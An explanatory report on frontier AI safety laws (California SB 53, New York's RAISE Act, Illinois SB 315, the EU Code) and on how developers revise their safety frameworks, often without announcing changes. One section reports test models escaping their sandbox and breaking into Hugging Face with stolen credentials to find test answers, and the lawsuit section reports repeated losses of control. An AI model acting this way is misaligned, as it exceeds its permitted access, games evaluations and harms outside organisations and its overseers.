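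The September accord further complicates the centre's position. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that government testers have access to secret information about threats, which private evaluators generally lack. Another is that a developer may find a government harder to drop than a contractor. It can decline a voluntary government test, but it can also limit a private evaluator's access or stop using its work. The American centre currently has agreements with five leading developers, but the public cannot see how it uses them.

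## Laws that make a developer's own safety framework enforceable

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to make developers keep their safety commitments, which testing institutes cannot do. All three require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and allow the state to seek a penalty if a developer does not follow its framework. The EU does something similar through the AI Act and its Code of Practice, though the Code prescribes more of what a developer must do.

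With this method, legislators don't have to decide which tests or safeguards a model needs, a decision that could be out of date before the law took effect. The method also builds on existing documents. California's legislature noted in the findings at the start of SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

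### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covers a developer as soon as training begins. If Bramble used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply to the model.

The framework duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

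- national and international standards, and industry best practice
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards against those risks
- reviews of risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights
- critical safety incidents
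- internal governance to make sure that staff follow the framework
- risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The law requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, but it doesn't set any thresholds or require the company to stop when it reaches one.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

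Large developers must also report on each new model, explain changes to their frameworks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

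Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty applies to failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about risks or compliance, and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face this fine.

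Late amendments cut the maximum penalty for one violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For Bramble, which has yearly revenue of $1 billion, that lowered the maximum from 1% of revenue to 0.1%. The statute does not specify how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap. If Bramble skipped a promised test on three models, a court might find one violation or three.

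### The same promise with "will" and with "may"

Suppose Bramble's framework commits it to having outside experts test the filters before it releases any model that reaches its biological threshold. Bramble 4 reaches the threshold, but the experts are busy and Bramble launches the model without the test. Bramble has failed to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million without showing that the filters were weak or that anyone was harmed.

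If the framework instead says that Bramble *may* have outside experts test the filters, Bramble can launch without the test and still comply, because the test was optional. The launch is just as risky.

The weaker wording does not protect Bramble if the company misleads people about what it did. The company must also disclose in its report on Bramble 4 how far outside evaluators were involved. The table is based on the assumption that a court treats each kind of breach as one violation.

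| What Bramble does after skipping the experts | Maximum penalty with "will" | Maximum penalty with "may" |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses that no outsiders took part | $1 million, for breaking its framework | None |
| Leaves the subject out of its report | $2 million, for breaking its framework and publishing an incomplete report | $1 million, for the incomplete report |
| Claims that the experts tested the filters | $2 million, for breaking its framework and making a false statement | $1 million, for the false statement |

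Real promises are often less clear than either version. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, according to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous"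 and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

This dispute was about an unstated condition, but the effect resembles a change from "will" to "may". If a company can decide what its promise means after releasing the model, the promise is weaker than readers thought. SB 53 has an exception for people who act reasonably and in good faith, but it covers only misleading statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still have failed to follow it. A court would have to decide what the framework required. At the time, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

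### Do these laws reward weak promises?

Enforcing a developer's own framework gives its lawyers a reason to advise it to promise less, as the "will" and "may" example suggests, because a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Two developers could behave the same way, and only the one with the more ambitious framework would face a fine. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

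Defenders can reply that companies could break even a firm promise without a legal penalty before the law, so a cautious promise that the state can enforce may protect the public better than a bold one that it can't. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments once models become more capable or competition grows. A developer also cannot drop any of the ten subjects, and it has to publish its wording, so customers and researchers can compare it with rivals' promises.

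Publicity is a fairly weak safeguard by itself. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to published frameworks suggest that companies were making vague promises in public before any state could fine them. The objection therefore seems right that fines encourage companies to weaken their promises. The strength of that incentive is less certain, since $1 million is little to a company with billions in revenue and hardly worth rewriting a safety policy to avoid. But such a small fine also doesn't give companies much reason to keep their promises, and the embarrassment of losing a case may matter more to them than the money.

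Anthropic has dealt with the incentive by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

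On a plain reading of SB 53, California could fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework but not simply for breaking its voluntary policy. This is partly what critics of the method would predict, because a company can put a stricter promise in the document that carries no fine. However, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not safely claim to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it. If companies had to put every aspiration into one enforceable document, some would probably delete them. But when there are two documents, readers need to know which one binds the company.

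### The EU's minimum requirements

Legislators can also respond to weak promises by specifying more of what a company must do, and the EU has done this more than California. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to developers that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act requires these developers, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice explains how they can do so.

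*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, compares the Code with SB 53. The Code requires signatories to assess and manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. SB 53 requires Bramble to describe how it protects its model weights and then to do what it has described. The Code requires a signatory to define which attackers it will protect its weights against, including at least insiders and outside attackers other than governments, and to adopt measures adequate to that goal, so Bramble could not comply by writing that it "may" protect its weights. The Code counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. It also sets rules on outside evaluators, a matter SB 53 leaves to the developer.

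OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the European Commission warns companies that have not signed to expect more detailed scrutiny, possibly including more requests for information and for access to test their models.

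Signatories were to follow the Code from August 2025, but the Commission was not due to start enforcing these duties until August 2026. During the first year, the Code worked much like a voluntary commitment, except that companies knew when enforcement was due to begin. These dates don't show whether the AI Office has since used its powers against a developer, or how strictly it interprets a signatory's framework.

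### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, according to Kodama and Chen. Unlike SB 53, the signed version has no whistleblower protections, although CSIS notes that the original bill had them.

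Illinois went further on enforcement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audit clause, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), covers the requirements of the section that contains the framework duty.

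Under California's method, if Bramble falsely claimed that experts had tested its filters, the Attorney General might learn the truth only from a whistleblower or a journalist. An auditor could ask for the experts' report and find that there wasn't one. SB 315 sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An audit wouldn't fix weak wording, however, because a company that had promised only that it "may" use experts would pass even if it used none.

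According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement for outside assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. A similar requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025 for signatories of the Code; enforcement due from August 2026 |
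| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses whether it used them | Developer discloses whether it used them | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

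Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that some duties under the Illinois law, including those protecting whistleblowers, start in 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. SB 53 was therefore the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. Illinois's penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

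Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. This is particularly plausible for audits, since a company has one safety framework for its models and an auditor hired to comply with Illinois law would check much of the same conduct that matters in California.

### The Hugging Face break-in

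In July 2026 a case arose that SB 53's incident rules did not clearly cover. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarises the company's account.

The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a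 more capable, unreleased model.

Whether OpenAI had to report this to California depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer's loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
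4. A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the definition, which is the same in all three states, to the break-in. It injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, which rules out every category except deception. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public information whether they had tried to hide this or had simply used every means available. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and not deception. The hardest requirement to meet is an increase in catastrophic risk, because the incident was far from causing mass casualties or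 $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report.

Other sources were more definite. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) states that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, and KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute supports the more cautious reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question, and an incident in the deception category does not need to have hurt anyone.

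The gap was partly deliberate, because late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told KQED that he still considered the law strong, that he had worked to write a bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. The break-in would fit more easily under the EU's Code, which has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches that requires no injury and sets a five-day reporting deadline.

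California would have learned little from a report in any case, and OpenAI's voluntary account was already more informative. The reporting form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so people outside government might have learned nothing.

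The argument that SB 53 did not cover the break-in applies only to incident reporting. A developer can also violate the law by not following its own framework, even if no reportable incident occurs. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin and Johnston argued that the unreleased model seemed to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which the framework calls for safeguards before development can continue. If they were right and OpenAI had continued without those safeguards, it would have broken its own rules, and the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. Such a case would apply SB 53's method directly, but the state would have to prove what the model could do and what safeguards OpenAI had in place at the time.

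### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) both report claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and more general than SB 53. Neither article mentions SB 53. The complaint could still use it to support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

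Under that law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers the public and that its potential harm outweighs its social value. The case covers more than Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and its models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

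Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argued that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

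The older laws have a practical advantage over SB 53, whose penalty clause offers only fines. Under the older laws, Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is seeking fines of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, they would total $3.5 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

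The suit is therefore poor evidence that SB 53 has failed, because a prosecutor seeking such an order would have had reason to use the older laws anyway. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a developer that complies with it can still face a suit like this one.

The suit also bears on the worry about weak promises. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety and security assurances deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the court agrees, a company could be liable for a public safety promise even if the promise was never in its SB 53 framework. A voluntary policy kept separate from that framework would then carry more risk than it would under SB 53 alone.

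### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override any of these state laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law (preemption). SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Congress rejected early attempts to suspend state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a large budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

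The administration then tried to act without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state law.

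Legal pressure may still affect states before a court decides that question. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. No state has made a similar retreat on frontier safety, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after Trump's order.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also have copied much of the states' method into federal law by requiring large developers to publish a framework and hire licensed auditors every six months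 to check whether they followed it.

The draft's penalties were much heavier than California's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. If Bramble ignored a promise in its framework for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. So preemption would not have weakened the rules in every respect. However, both the federal duties and the main limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

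Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate on 1 December, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association favoured one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. His examples came mainly from online safety laws. Conflicting rules are a less serious problem for frontier developers, since the three state laws are so similar and apply mostly to large companies.

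According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan proposed a version with "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protected people less, but leave more protective ones in force. If Congress adopted the June draft's rules on that basis, New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline, because the draft generally allowed 15 days. An audit every six months would replace Illinois's yearly one. Other comparisons would be harder, such as between a yearly audit with published results and a more frequent but confidential one, and Congress would have to settle who decides which is more protective.

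## How safety frameworks are revised and what companies disclose about it

A state gains little from being able to fine a developer for breaking its safety framework if the developer rewrites a commitment before breaking it. Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth version in under three years. Scores for a framework on a single date, such as those from Stelling and colleagues, can therefore be outdated within months.

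### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the EU regulate both safety frameworks and revisions to them. SB 53's rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and the EU's are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt its framework or its own adherence |
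| What the company must explain | Why it made a material modification | How and why it made any update, in a changelog with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| What the public sees | The new framework and the justification, with redactions where necessary | A summary, if the public needs one for assessing or reducing the risks |

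SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, so each company initially decides whether a change needs explaining. Companies also have 30 days to publish a change and its justification, so they can release a model before the change is public. Suppose that on 1 March a company changes "will" to "may" in its promise of outside testing, and on 10 March it releases a model without the test. It could publish the new wording and its justification as late as 31 March, three weeks after the launch. The statute does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

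Under the Code, the AI Office would see Bramble's new framework, unredacted, within five business days of final internal approval. Bramble's yearly assessment would also have to record any cases in which the company had not followed its framework, and why, though the public might see neither document.

### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn about a framework revision from the company's own account of it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve developers that have one, along with their changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies that mark every edit). Five developers had never issued a second labelled version. For the other seven, the study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

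The coding had four steps:

1. Find every statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may".
2. Look for the same commitment in the next version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document. Record new commitments as additions.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.
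4. Check whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

If a change both strengthened and weakened a commitment, it counted as a weakening.

The last step is to sort material changes into announced, partly announced and silent. In 2026, Meta replaced its rule against releasing models at its "high" risk threshold with one allowing release with safeguards. Meta stated this directly in its changelog, so the change counts as announced. In 2025, OpenAI added a footnote under which a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. OpenAI didn't mention the footnote in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so this change counts as silent.

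Microsoft only partly disclosed a change to its framework in 2026. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft described the change only as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the discussions could become less frequent. It cited regulation as the reason for a weaker promise, but SB 53 and the Code set only a yearly minimum, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month schedule. It seems to have adopted the legal minimum as its new standard.

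Zhu calculates two rates for each revision. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14, which it alluded to but did not describe, and did not announce the other 10. The lenient rate of unannounced changes is therefore 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24. The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes, is (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57.

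### Most changes go at least partly unannounced

Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account from the company. Together they contained 392 material changes. Companies did not mention 64% of these changes on the strict reading of their disclosures, or 30% on the lenient one.

| Revision | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
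| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, first to second | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

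Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest rate. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions, that difference could be due to chance.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rates. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64% to 71%.

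Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but two in Meta's framework in March 2025 were material. One narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that only match the most capable existing ones.

The study also covers the direction of change, this time including xAI. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Including the 173 new commitments in the total lowers the share to about 48%. Meta's revision alone added 57 commitments. But a company can add many small promises while loosening an important one, so it makes sense to look at existing commitments separately.

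Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, they did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mention the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but are less likely to make clear whether the promise became weaker or stronger. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold partly by AI progress accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", with no number, and in the announcement the company described its definitions as "sharpened".

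### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass over all 710 commitments. Zhu then examined 244 of them individually and was the only person to check the coding by hand. Claude models also repeated the coding to test its reliability. Zhu wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled disputes, so agreement among the models shows that they could apply the rules consistently but doesn't show that the rules or Zhu's decisions were right.

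Two Claude models that had not done the first pass coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction they went. It matched less well on the central question of whether the company had announced a change. The agreement scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were still close to Zhu's 58%, at 52% and 55%.

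The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies fully announce only a minority of their changes is therefore fairly solid, but the share they do not mention at all depends heavily on how generously someone reads a changelog.

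Using Claude as the coder could raise another concern, because Claude's developer, Anthropic, also wrote two of the revisions, which account for 42% of the changes. Those two revisions have a combined strict rate of 62%, close to the average, which gives no sign of favouritism but doesn't rule it out. Independent human coders could settle the question using the files Zhu has released.

The study has no comparison group. Banks or drug companies might describe revisions to their own safety documents just as poorly, in which case 64% would be ordinary. The rates also depend on how finely each document is divided. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. The study also gives every material change the same weight, whether a company renames a committee's role or drops a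 promise to halt training.

### Before and after January 2026

The combined strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after. If the law's duty to justify changes had made companies more open, one would expect the rate to have fallen.

Different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods, so these figures cannot show that the law failed. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the date, and OpenAI appears only before it. Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear in both periods. Google DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48%, while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. With so few revisions, one unusual document can move the average by several points.

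SB 53 also did not clearly apply to all five later documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is not the document the company uses to comply with the law. The cutoff date does not suit the EU Code either, because signatories were to follow the Code from August 2025, and Google DeepMind's "before" revision came a month later. A company could also comply with SB 53 without lowering its rate, since the law requires it to justify a modification but not to list the individual changes.

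A more direct test would be whether a company covered by the law published any justification at all. By June 2026 xAI had renamed its document using terms close to SB 53's "frontier AI framework", and that month it issued a version with 44 material changes. One change removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no account of the revision. If xAI relies on this document under SB 53, and the changes amount to a material modification, it owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu does not allege a violation, and the before-and-after comparison omits this case because there is no account to score.

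### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledges that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the recommendations alone.

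Suppose Bramble adopted each version in turn. It is developing a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and its safeguards are not ready.

| Bramble's situation | Under version 2.2 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Hold back until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
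| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards | Hold back until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it matches them |
| At least one such competitor has weak safeguards | Hold back until safeguards are adequate | No commitment to delay |

In a race, the most likely of these situations is probably a close competitor with weak safeguards, and there the promise to wait no longer applies. Under version 3.0, Bramble would still have to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It could also choose to pause, as Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1.

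Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. A single company might also be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place, and Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that the highest level of security for model weights would probably require help from the national security community. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

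Anthropic also blamed government inaction. It had expected governments to coordinate safeguards as the dangers became clear, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. If this is accurate, governments influenced Anthropic's framework partly by failing to act. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in loosening the promise, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Its explanation does fit the timing, since the federal government had revoked Executive Order 14110 a year earlier without a comparable replacement.

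Anthropic disclosed the main change but not all of its parts. Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, and Anthropic's account of the changes did not connect the two. Zhu counts the removal of a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances as announced, because Anthropic had explained in general terms that it was loosening its unilateral commitments, though readers could not have told from that explanation that deleting weights was among them.

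Anthropic published a redline for the revision before version 3.0 and for every revision since, but not for version 3.0 itself, which Anthropic (2026) describes on its page of past versions as a comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of the commitments it removed.

### OpenAI's clause on outside and government access

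In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases to deepen testing. The April 2025 version keeps only a clause on third-party evaluation, which leaves such testing to OpenAI's discretion. According to Zhu, neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the change.

OpenAI gave no specific reason for making its promise of government access optional. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives only general reasons for the revision: a sharper focus on particular risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models and discloses results.

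OpenAI did announce a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Journalists could question this change immediately because OpenAI had listed it, but they would have had to compare the two documents line by line to find the change to the access clause.

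OpenAI has continued to give governments access to its models. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, more than a year and a half after OpenAI changed the clause in its Preparedness Framework. But because of that change, OpenAI could now refuse a government tester without breaking a promise in the framework.

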